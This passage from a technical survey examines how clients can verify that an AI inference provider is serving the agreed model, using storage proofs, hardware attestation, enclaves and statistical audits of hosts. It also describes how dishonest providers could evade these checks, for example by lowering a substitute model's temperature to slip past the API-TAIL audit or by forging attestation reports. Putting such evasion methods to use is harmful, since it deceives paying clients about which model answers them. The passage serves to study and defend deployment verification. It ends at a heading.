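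The proof may not even show that the weights are on the provider's disk. *Shelby* (2025), the paper that introduced the network, assumes that a provider with a valid proof keeps the data locally. Crystal and colleagues find this reasonable for Shelby, because a provider would have to read ten other pieces of data to rebuild a missing one. With four checks a month, that would cost about 16 times as much as storing it. But anyone can download the weights of an open model in full. At their estimate of $2 per terabyte read, a provider checked once a month would save money by downloading the model for each check and deleting it afterwards.

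With a closed model, the client doesn't have the file, so it can't calculate the root and would have to trust the model's maker to publish the right one.

Timing matters even more. A provider that loses its only copy of a file in the second week will fail a check at the end of the month, so that one check is evidence about the whole month. But a provider that has used the wrong model for three weeks can load the right one before the check, so a monthly proof of use would have to cover the individual requests.

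Much of the 2022 protocol could stay the same. Abadi and colleagues designed the general version for any service in which the client can verify that the provider applied an agreed function to an agreed input. For a model, the parties would begin with a commitment to the weights and settings. Both would sign every request and answer, so that the provider couldn't omit any and the client couldn't invent any. At the end of the month, the provider would commit to the complete list before the client drew a random sample.

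For each request in the sample, the provider would then have to prove that the committed weights, with the agreed settings, produced the answer the client received. If the model picks its words partly at random, the parties would also have to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise the provider could search for random numbers that make the agreed model produce a cheaper model's answer. If the provider substituted another model for 1% of requests, a sample of 460 would let the client detect it about 99% of the time. A Merkle tree can supply the commitments to the weights and the list, but it can't be used to prove that the provider calculated an answer with those weights.

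## Attested hardware: a packet filter, then language-model services

A storage proof shows that the provider has the agreed weights, but not that it used them to answer a request. Attested hardware addresses this gap with a chip in the provider's machine that signs a statement about which program the machine has loaded. The client trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

Gong, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Verifiable In-network Filtering for DDoS defense*, tried this in almost the same situation as RemoteGate's. Their system, VIF, lets a network under attack (the client) ask a distant network (the provider) to drop some of the packets addressed to the client. The client writes the rules, for example "drop half of the web connections to my network", so it knows exactly what should be running. The provider learns the rules too.

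VIF is designed for a malicious provider that fully controls its own network. To save equipment, such a provider might send only 10 of every 50 gigabits of traffic through the filter and either pass or drop all the rest. It might also use the attack as an excuse to hurt a competitor, by dropping 80% of the connections from one neighbouring network and only 20% of those from another. A RemoteGate client would not detect any excessive dropping.

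### Enclaves and remote attestation

The VIF filter runs in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't tamper with, even with full control of the operating system. VIF uses SGX, Intel's version of this technology. Before the client sends its rules, it checks the enclave by remote attestation:

1. The provider loads the filter program into the enclave, and the processor calculates a hash of what was loaded, called the measurement.
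2. The client sends a fresh challenge, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
3. The enclave returns a report containing the measurement, signed with a key that belongs to the processor.
4. An attestation service run by Intel, or by somebody with a certificate from Intel, confirms that the signature comes from a genuine processor.
5. The client compares the measurement with that of the program it expects. VIF's code is public, so the client can inspect it first.
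6. The client opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave and submits its rules.

In a test with the provider in South Asia and Intel's service in Virginia, this took about three seconds, including 29 milliseconds on the provider's machine.

### How a provider can get around a correct filter

Attestation shows that the right program is in the enclave, but the provider still controls everything that enters and leaves it. Suppose a rule lets through at most 100 packets a second from any one address. The enclave needs a clock to apply this rule, and the provider can delay the messages that carry the time. If the enclave's clock runs at half speed, honest visitors get only half their allowance. The provider could also send packets under a visitor's address until that visitor's allowance is used up.

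Gong and colleagues therefore allow only rules that depend on the packet itself. In general, a filter could base its decision on a packet p, the time p arrived, and all the packets before it. VIF's decision is f(p), where f uses five header fields, which are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the protocol. The provider can delay packets or add its own without changing the filter's decision on any other packet.

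VIF does not need to store earlier decisions to enforce a rule such as "drop half of the connections". The filter combines a packet's five header fields with a secret number, hashes the result, and allows the packet if the hash falls in the lower half of the possible range. All packets in a connection have the same five header fields, so they get the same decision, as the rule requires. To save computing time, the filter turns these decisions into ordinary rules every few seconds.

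Because of this restriction, VIF can't detect attacks that show only in the order or content of requests, so Gong and colleagues recommend it only against attacks that overwhelm a network by sheer volume.

The provider can also bypass the filter by dropping packets before they reach it, dropping packets the filter has allowed, or putting a copy of a blocked packet back into the traffic. The enclave can't detect any of this, so the parties have to compare records.

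### Comparing packet counts

The filter keeps a count-min sketch, a fixed-size table of counters, because a full list of packets would not fit in the enclave. VIF's table has two rows of about 65,000 counters each. For each packet, the filter uses two hash functions, one per row, to choose a counter in each row, and adds one to both. At eight bytes per counter, the table takes up about 1 MB however many packets pass through.

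The enclave keeps one table for incoming packets and another for those it allows. The client builds its own table from the packets it receives and compares it with the enclave's table of allowed ones. Some of the client's counts will be too high if the provider has put back a blocked packet, and too low if it has dropped an allowed one. A dropped packet and an added one cancel out only if they share a counter in both rows, which happens for about one random pair in four billion. A provider that knew the hash functions could search for such pairs, so the enclave and the client should keep them secret.

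Only the neighbouring networks know which packets they handed to the provider, so they have to check the table of incoming packets. If they don't check it, the provider can drop packets before they reach the filter without being detected.

This signal is much better than RemoteGate's because it doesn't depend on the attacker. Even when there is no attack, ordinary visitors' packets should appear in both the enclave's table and the client's. If the provider has bypassed the filter, the client receives packets that the enclave never counted.

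The comparison can still make an honest provider look guilty, because other networks between the filter and the client may lose packets and the client can't see where they were lost. VIF lets the client test these networks by routing its incoming traffic around each one for tens of seconds at a time. If the losses stop when the traffic avoids one network, that network is probably responsible. If they continue on every route, the client may conclude that the provider is to blame. The test takes time, and it fails if somebody drops all the traffic between the filter and the client. The internet also loses a few packets in normal operation, so a practical client would have to tolerate small differences.

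VIF has no arbiter. The parties agree on rounds of a few minutes, and either can leave if it suspects the other. An arbiter would have better evidence than in RemoteGate, because the provider can't alter the enclave's table, but the client could still invent its own table.

### Speed and reach

One modest server filtered 10 gigabits per second, the full capacity of its network link, with 3,000 rules. With the shortest packets, the speed fell to 8 gigabits per second. The filter reaches these speeds by copying only a few header fields into the enclave instead of whole packets. With more than about 3,000 rules it slows down quickly, because the enclave has only about 92 MB of usable memory.

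For larger attacks, several enclaves divide the rules among themselves. An ordinary machine outside the enclaves distributes the packets, and each enclave reports any packet that doesn't match its own rules. VIF's headline figures of 500 gigabits per second and 150,000 rules come from a test of the algorithm that divides the rules, which took at most 40 seconds. Gong and colleagues did not filter live traffic at that rate, which they estimate would take 50 servers costing $100,000 in total.

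They suggest starting at internet exchange points, where many networks hand traffic to each other. Their simulation used the addresses of 3 million misconfigured name servers and 250,000 hijacked devices as attackers, and 1,000 randomly chosen small internet providers as victims. With filters at five large exchange points, about 60% of the attack traffic passed through a filter for the median victim. With 25 exchange points, this rose to over 75%, and to 80 to 90% for the best-placed quarter of victims.

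All this assumes that the enclave works as advertised. Gong and colleagues set aside attacks on the hardware, including side-channel attacks, which extract an enclave's secrets from clues such as timing. They also assume that their own code contains no back door.

### Requests that only the enclave can read

An enclave with 92 MB of memory is far too small for a large language model. Newer hardware can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) together with the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's calculations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes such a system. An Intel processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has, and the hardware also encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs. The client gets one signed report on the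 virtual machine and another on the GPUs.

VIF needed packet counts because a packet can reach the client without passing through the filter. With a language model, encryption can prevent such a detour, because the model has to read a request before it can answer. Tinfoil's *How to verify* explains how the company, which runs models in enclaves, does this. When the enclave starts, it generates a public key and a secret key. The secret key stays in the enclave's encrypted memory, and the public key becomes part of the attestation report. Before sending a request, the client's software fetches and checks the report, and compares the measured code with a release in a public log, as described in Tinfoil's *Simple attestation architecture*. It then encrypts each request with the enclave's public key. If the provider redirects the request to a cheaper model on another machine, that machine can't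 read it.

This protection covers every request, so a provider gains nothing by diverting even 1% of them to another program. It also solves the timing problem of monthly proofs, because the secret key disappears when the machine restarts. A provider therefore can't load the right program for the check, restart with another, and go on reading requests encrypted with the old key. The client has to repeat the check when it connects to a new enclave, but its software can do this automatically.

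The protection is weaker if the encryption ends before the request reaches the model. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, the developer Juraj Bednar examined such a service from the company Venice. Its first enclave is a gateway that decrypts the request and sends it through a router to a GPU machine. The client relies on the gateway's code to check that machine, but Bednar found that the gateway recorded the result and did not stop the request if the check failed. The gateway also built its program at start-up instead of running a fixed one that the hardware had measured. Most importantly for a client that has paid for a particular model, the attestation covered neither the software that served the model nor the weights, so a service like this can give clients more privacy without showing them which model answered.

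### Whether the report covers the weights

An attestation report can omit a model's weights. Tinfoil (2026) explains that the hardware measures what is in the machine at launch, but the weights are loaded from disk afterwards. A provider could therefore pass the check with genuine software and then load a smaller model.

Tinfoil solves this with a Merkle tree, the structure that the 2022 storage protocol used to prove individual blocks. A tool packs the weights into a read-only volume and calculates the root of the tree. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the root goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the command that starts the operating system. The hardware includes that command in its measurement. The measured software checks data from the disk against the root on every read and rejects anything that doesn't match. Unlike a storage proof, the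 report covers the program that calculates the answer as well as the check on the weights.

Cai and colleagues describe a similar check on the hash of the weights, for both open and closed models. What the client can compare the hash with depends on which kind of model it is:

| What the client compares | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The client's own calculation from the public file | A value published by the model's maker or an auditor |
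| Measurement of the software | Published code that the client or others have reviewed | The same, if the maker publishes its code |

With a closed model, the client can use the hash to check whether the weights have changed, but not whether the maker named the right ones originally. Detecting a change is useful to a client that tested the model in January and wants the same one in June.

An auditor could help with the first part. In another post, Tinfoil (2026) describes a trial in which the organisation Pour Demain used an enclave to examine a model's internal workings. Auditors can be sure that they are testing the right weights without the model's owner handing over the weights. The auditor could then publish the hash for clients to look for in their own reports.

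Some systems measure the software but use the attestation mainly to protect the model's owner. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a reference design in which the weights stay encrypted outside the protected machine, and the machine gets the production keys only if its measurements are approved. This assures the owner that no unapproved program can read the weights. To know which weights the program read, a client still needs a published hash.

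The software measurement is also useful only once somebody has matched it to a program. *Verifying deployment*, a guide for customers of the AI company Cohere, lists separate measurements for the firmware, the operating system and the inference software. It treats outdated firmware as a warning rather than a failure, so the customer has to decide whether the missing updates matter. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a measurement helps only if it can be matched to source code that somebody has reviewed. This requires reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same program, with the same hash.

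### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An iPhone or Mac can send requests that are too demanding for its own model to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Users don't choose the provider or pay for each request, but the service shows how much of the checking a device can do for its owner.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that are built with Apple's own chips and run only code Apple has signed. They have no remote login that would let staff change the running software. Apple records the measurements of all this code in a public log and can't remove an entry without outsiders noticing. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match an entry in the log can read it. The encrypted request includes the prompt, the desired model and its settings, so a machine along the way can't secretly lower the settings.

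Apple could still release bad software, but it would have to record the release in the public log. Apple also promises to publish the programs themselves, so that researchers can inspect them and run them on a Mac. It allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to do this, so devices may trust a program before outsiders can examine it.

A provider might also treat one user worse than the others, for example by giving them a cheaper model. Apple's system would make this harder because it hides who sent each request. An outside company relays the requests and conceals the user's internet address, and the system that assigns requests to servers gets no information that identifies the user. Apple designed these measures to stop an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it.

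Apple's promises about the weights are less specific. It says model files have the same protection against tampering as the code, but it promises public measurements only for the code. A user can therefore expect the server to reject altered model files, but has no published hash showing which model they contain.

Outside researchers had to check for model changes by other means. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found a way to send their own questions to the service and tested it from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated some questions and found that the answers had not changed, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. When they used one common way of asking the questions, the model scored lower on a general knowledge test than Apple had reported. They list a slightly different model as one possible reason, but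 think differences in configuration and set-up matter more.

They also criticise the lack of reproducible builds. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and outsiders can't compile it to obtain the programs that Apple runs. The published code checks the signature on a token that gives a device access to the service, but in one experiment Apple's servers accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The check seems to be in the code but not switched on. This flaw doesn't affect which model runs, but a setting that does could differ from the published code in the same way.

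Other companies ask users for more trust. For the initial release of its Private AI Compute service, Google had an outside auditor review the design and said it planned to add further attestation. Even a thorough audit doesn't let a user's device check the server before sending a request.

### What attestation costs

The most obvious drawback is lower speed, because the hardware has to encrypt data as it moves. The slowdown depends heavily on how the provider runs the model. Cai and colleagues measured 15.4% lower throughput on an NVIDIA H100 GPU when it handled one request at a time, but only 2.9% when it handled 64 at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4 to 8% on the same type of GPU, which also shrank as the workload grew. For models that ran on CPUs alone, throughput fell by less than 10%, though answers could take up to 20% longer.

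Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, looked for the causes on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same machine, with and without the protection. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, but standard software could lose 30 to 40%.

Most of this difference came from how the software sends instructions to the GPU. Each instruction passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. In a small test program, producing one token took about 181 instructions. With the protection on, each token took 2.4 times as long when the program sent the instructions one by one, but only 4% longer when it recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single instruction.

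Large models have additional overhead because they run on several GPUs that exchange encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of about 1.5% with four GPUs and 3% with eight for the same model, so a provider shouldn't use more GPUs than the model needs. Additional tools can also slow the system. In the Pour Demain trial, a model with about 744 billion weights had an overhead of 33 to 38% on eight GPUs with the auditors' tools attached.

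These figures exclude the time needed to start and attest the protected machine, which matters most to a provider that often switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which switching models was faster without the protection.

For a provider with steady traffic, though, a 3% loss is small. It raises the cost of each answer by about 3%, whereas the fee in the RemoteGate example had to exceed the running cost by 45% to make honesty profitable. Attestation also doesn't depend on the provider wanting to make a profit. But the provider has to install suitable hardware and let others examine its software, and one that substitutes cheaper models has a strong reason to refuse. Cai and colleagues count this need for cooperation among the main drawbacks.

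### When the provider can open the machine

Attackers with physical access to the machines have broken the assumptions behind some of this hardware. This weakness is especially serious for deployment verification, because the provider being checked usually owns the machine or rents it from someone who does. A provider that extracted a chip's signing key could produce a valid report for a program it wasn't running.

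Bednar thinks a large chip manufacturer is unlikely to help a small provider forge reports, because discovery would ruin the manufacturer's reputation. He argues that when researchers find a flaw in the hardware, clients can stop trusting reports from the affected chips until it is fixed. Clients would have no warning of a flaw that only the provider knew about.

Apple assumes that some attackers will have physical access to its servers and the skill to defeat some of their protections. It therefore aims to make such attacks expensive and limit what they can achieve. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper-detection switch. When the server arrives at the data centre, several teams check it again while an outside observer monitors the process. A user's device also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers,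 so one compromised server can read only a small part of the traffic.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to machines that it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that Google would run some of the more demanding requests in its data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple still controls the software, but its position is now much like that of a client that needs to check a remote provider. It keeps a public, append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could expose users' data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two sources of trust from independent manufacturers, so extracting one manufacturer's key would not be enough to forge a complete report.

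Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview period that summer. An insurance company that rents a language model could demand reports signed by two manufacturers, if its provider offered them. The insurer could hardly arrange for images of the components or an observer in the data centre, so it would have to trust someone else's assurance that nobody had opened the server.

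## Testing a host of an open-weight model against a reference copy

If the developer of the agreed model has published its weights, an auditor who can run the model can put the same questions to the provider and to a reference copy and compare the answers. The auditor doesn't need an attestation report or any other help from the provider.

A company that sells access to an open-weight model is a host, and clients can often choose among many. On 5 October 2026, the price comparison *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 hosts for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July. The two hosts with the lowest input prices stored each weight in only four bits, and the host with the third-lowest didn't state its precision.

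Language models choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies rarely give the same long answer. The auditor therefore has to compare many answers and decide whether they differ more than chance would explain.

### Two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem, in which a statistician has two sets of data and asks whether they come from the same source. In their main experiments, the auditor used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage to be continued, and collected ten answers per prompt from each side. The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

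D = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the host's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the agreed model says "yes" 80% of the time while the substitute says it 50% of the time. Two answers from the agreed model match with probability 0.68, two from the substitute with probability 0.5, and one from each model with probability 0.5. D is then 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For two copies of the same model, D would average zero.

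To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random sets, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the original, the auditor flags the host.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models altered by lower precision or by watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected nearly every complete swap to a different model, and even swaps within Meta's Llama family about three times out of four.

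In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Llama models, run by nine companies. An endpoint is one host's service for one model. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the model. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost at most $1. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

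A failed test doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference copy's, which could be due to a different model or a lower temperature. The distance is also only a rough guide to quality. On programming tasks, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

### Ranking each answer

A dishonest host could easily notice an auditor asking the same question ten times. In the rank-based uniformity test that Zhu and colleagues designed to avoid such patterns, the host receives each prompt only once, and the prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT. The auditor proceeds as follows:

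1. Send 100 different prompts to the host and collect one answer to each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference copy.
3. Score every answer. For each token, the reference copy lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor notes the position of the one that was actually used. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so an answer made of predictable words scores low.
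4. For each prompt, calculate the share r of reference answers that score lower than the host's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host runs the agreed model, its answer is simply a 101st draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere among the other 100. A substitute that prefers less predictable words will produce too many high values. For the last step, the auditor sorts the n values and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

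ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The further the real values are from these positions, the larger ω² becomes, and the auditor flags the host if a value that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the two-sample test, giving each 100 requests to the host and limiting answers to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. They scored each test by its average detection probability as the substitution rate varied from 0 to 100%. A useless test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test scored 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, and the two-sample test scored 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. Against 8-bit versions, neither scored above 0.16, and both were close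 to useless for two of the three models. Both tests did better when the host secretly added instructions that switched off the model's safety training. The rank test then scored 0.86 to 0.90, and the two-sample test scored 0.75 to 0.82.

They also tried both tests on commercial hosts. The two-sample test flagged one host's Mistral model every time, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The host's software omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, the two-sample test flagged the host 21% of the time.

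In 2025, Cai and colleagues applied the two-sample test to quantized versions of smaller models. It detected the change less than 20% of the time and usually about 5% of the time, which is roughly how often such a test flags an honest host. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even when one came from a reputable host, and concluded that differences in serving software can produce false results. Their detection rates are hard to reconcile with the 77.4% in the original paper, since both teams used 50-token answers at a temperature of 1. Some models may change less than others when their precision is reduced.

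Partial substitution is harder to detect because D shrinks with the square of the substitution rate. If the host in the yes-or-no example used the substitute for only 10% of requests, it would answer "yes" 77% of the time instead of 80%, and D would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018.

### Why an honest host has many possible distributions

Both tests check whether the host's answers match those of one reference copy run with particular settings. Honest hosts often use different settings, so both tests will flag many of them once the auditor collects enough answers.

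An honest host's answers may therefore follow any of several distributions, one for each acceptable set-up, and an auditor should flag a host only if its answers fit none of them. Gao and colleagues took a first step towards this by using two precisions. *API-TAIL* uses 16 to 19 set-ups, depending on the model and the type of request. They cover different temperatures, rules that limit the choice to the most likely tokens, penalties for repetition, a standing instruction and several precisions.

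TokenRhythm also sets a strict rule for false alarms. An audit counts as valid only if it flags each honest endpoint at most 10% of the time. A 10% limit on the average across endpoints would be much easier to meet. With 26 endpoints, an audit that always falsely accused one and never accused the others would have an average false-alarm rate of under 4%, despite the serious harm to the accused company.

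An earlier study by the same researchers found that the Qwen developer's own service penalizes repeated words. On short answers, their audit flagged this service 26.9% of the time when the family left out such penalties and 3.5% of the time when it included them.

But a larger family of honest set-ups makes cheating harder to detect. The alarm threshold has to be high enough that even the most unusual honest set-up doesn't trigger it, so a dishonest host can also deviate further without being caught. When the researchers recalibrated versions of the two older tests for the whole family and gave each 200 requests, neither ever detected a 10% substitution.

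### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* relies on the different effects of honest changes in settings and partial substitution. Lowering the temperature makes all of a host's answers somewhat more predictable, while sending 10% of requests to another model leaves most answers the same, though a few may contain words that the agreed model would hardly ever have used. The audit corrects for the general shift and then counts the answers that are still unusual.

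The auditor sees only the text the host returns. For each token in an answer, the reference copy calculates the probability q that it would have chosen that token itself. The surprisal, s = −log q, is high for unlikely tokens. Some positions in a text are naturally hard to predict, so the auditor subtracts H, the surprisal to be expected there, and adds up the differences over the whole answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer's score,

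z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each position. A typical answer from the agreed model has a z near zero, and a z of 3 means that the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

These values depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. The auditor therefore calculates z at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the sum of all 200 answers' scores is closest to zero. This temperature may differ from the host's real one because it also partly reflects the effect of penalties and other settings.

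Finally, the auditor counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, about one in 740 answers from an honest host would be above 3. Real set-ups produce more. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits with each set-up in the family, finds the count that 95% of that set-up's audits do not exceed, and takes the largest of these counts. For 200 answers, the thresholds ranged from five to eight.

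Without the correction for temperature, detection fell to zero in three of the four main tests. Estimating the temperature by maximum likelihood, the usual method, gave almost the same temperatures but left more odd answers from honest set-ups. On one set of long answers, this raised the threshold from five to ten, and the audit lost nearly all its power. The auditor also needs the probabilities of all possible tokens. Many services reveal only the 20 most likely, and with those alone, detection on the same long answers fell from 69% to 8%, because the telltale tokens are usually much further down the list.

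### What it detected

The evaluation covered two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. It used short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. The false-alarm rate was above 0.5% in only four of the 52 combinations of honest endpoint and answer length, and the highest rate was 6.9%.

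"Honest" here means that an endpoint's documentation and a brief test of its temperature setting gave no cause for suspicion. The researchers simulated dishonest hosts by mixing real answers from a substitute model with answers from their own copy of the agreed model. The table shows how often the audit detected several of these mixtures.

| Agreed model and substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% | 10%, with 400 requests |
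|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, replaced by a smaller-running sibling | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its predecessor on an outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| The same pair | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its predecessor on the developer's service | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

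Each audit used 200 requests, except in the last column. The researchers tested 16 combinations of substitute and answer length, and the median detection probability was 99% at a 10% substitution rate.

The third row shows why detection falls so quickly as the substitution rate drops. Its threshold is seven, so the auditor needs at least eight odd answers. At a rate of 10%, the substitute writes about 20 of the 200 answers, and about 40% of these have to be odd. At 5%, it writes only about ten, and eight of them have to be odd unless the agreed model also produces an odd answer.

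The last row is more worrying because the audit almost never detects the substitute, even though it is the same older model as in the row above. Doubling the number of requests doesn't help. The developer's service may produce more predictable wording. The audit counts only answers that are more surprising than expected, so a substitute with predictable wording might never trigger it. If that is the reason, a dishonest host could deliberately evade the audit by lowering the substitute's temperature. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, since they did not try the rank test against a host that knew how it worked.

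Cai and colleagues' conclusion about partial substitution by a different model therefore needs revising. A text-only audit can now detect most such substitutions when the substitution rate is 10%, without flagging honest hosts for their software or settings. Their conclusion about quantization still largely holds. Hosts that ran the agreed model with 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit of short answers. On long answers, the audit flagged three such hosts of the Gemma model 14 to 36% of the time, although two of the three also ignored the requested temperature.

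This is partly deliberate, because the honest family, the set-ups the auditor accepts as honest, includes 4-bit weights. A host can switch to any set-up in that family without being caught. A client that has paid for 16-bit weights could ask the auditor to remove lower precisions from the family, but the small differences would still be hard to detect. Standing instructions cause the opposite problem. One host openly adds its own, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones, although it may well have been running the right model.

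### When the developer tests the hosts

A model's developer also has a reason to check hosts, because clients may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that clients had no easy way to check. The company's test focuses on tool calls, in which the model sends a request to another program, such as a database search. The request has to follow a strict format, or the other program can't read it.

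In its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI sends 4,000 requests to each host and to its own service. It compares which requests led to a tool call and checks how many of the calls were in the right format. It measures agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the host's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the service agreed with itself only 76% of the time on average, so the company accepts any score above 73%.

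The most recent results by host are from 15 November 2025. These are some of the figures for Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Service | Tool calls | Agreement with the official service | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 73% or more | 100% |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 73% or more | 85.8% |
| Together | 1,893 | 73% or more | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.2% | 96.5% |
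| Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.1% |

Chutes called a tool in response to nearly every request. Its agreement score implies that it made about 98% of the calls the official service made, plus roughly 1,750 others. A different model, a wrong setting or faulty software could have caused this.

Software problems could plausibly explain many of the poor format scores. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with the published weights of an earlier Kimi K2 version and vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The article calls the initial performance "broken". In Moonshot's test of that version, only 76% of the calls made through vLLM were in the right format. Moonshot advises hosts to use guided encoding, which prevents the model from writing anything that violates the format. Guided encoding would do the same for another model, so a perfect format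 score is very weak evidence that a host is running the agreed one.

Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, and it advertises the better tool calls on its own service in its notice about the verifier. Clients can check some of the results themselves because the company has published the test program and half of the requests. A host could use the published requests to recognise the test, but an unusually good score on them would reveal this if Moonshot reported the scores for each half separately.

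The company has since replaced the test with a broader one. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, reports that many strange results had come from wrong settings for temperature and similar parameters. The new verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. A long mathematics test is meant to expose quantization damage that short answers can hide. Moonshot's own service scored 98.4% on it, which gives hosts a figure to match. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement includes scores only for its own service. The company has also released newer models, most recently Kimi K3.1 Pro (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so the results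 from November 2025 are of little use to a client choosing a host today.

Another developer, MiniMax, runs a similar programme with somewhat newer figures. In February 2026, four outside hosts of its M2.5 model scored 98.9 to 99.3% on the same F1 measure of agreement with the official service on tool calls, above the minimum of 98%. A month earlier, one host of the previous model scored 81%, and 16% of its requests failed even after ten attempts. The June 2026 figures for the M3 model cover only MiniMax's own service.

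### From the sample to the client's own requests

All these tests support a conclusion about answers sampled during a particular period. Whether it extends to other answers depends on how the auditor chose the sample. If Moonshot tests a host on a Tuesday with its own account, the result describes how the host treated Moonshot's requests that day. An insurance company that uses the same host for its claims letters can't be sure from that result that its own requests went to the same model.

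The insurer could audit answers it has already received. *API-TAIL* and the rank test need only one answer per prompt, so the insurer could draw 200 letters at random from those it sent the host in June and give them to the auditor with the host's summaries. The host would have written the summaries before anyone knew which ones the auditor would score, so it could not have treated those differently. The auditor would have to read the letters, which may be confidential, and calibrate the threshold on similar texts. The result would apply to all the insurer's letters in June, but not to those of other clients.

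Even then, a pass would rule out some substitutions much more firmly than others. The host would almost certainly have failed if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had written 10% of the long answers in the experiment, but it would have passed 81% of the time if the older Qwen model on the outside host had written 5% of them.

The insurer couldn't tell from a failed audit which summaries came from another model, so it couldn't claim a refund for particular ones. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the two-sample and rank tests check only whether answers fit a distribution. If the host shared the seed, the starting number its software uses to generate random choices, the auditor could repeat those choices and check individual answers. This would again require the host's cooperation.

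The audit of June's letters also provides no evidence about July, when the host may have changed its software or decided to run a different model. The insurer would need to test a new sample each month and allow for the false alarms that accumulate over repeated tests.

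## Testing a closed model without a copy of it

An insurance company that rents a closed model can't have an auditor run a reference copy, because the weights are secret. This rules out the rank test and the *API-TAIL* audit, since both need the probabilities that the agreed model would give to each word. If the company buys through a reseller, it can instead send the same questions to the official endpoint, which the model's developer runs, and compare the answers. If it buys directly from the developer, it can only compare today's answers with a record of earlier ones.

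### Fingerprints from simple choices

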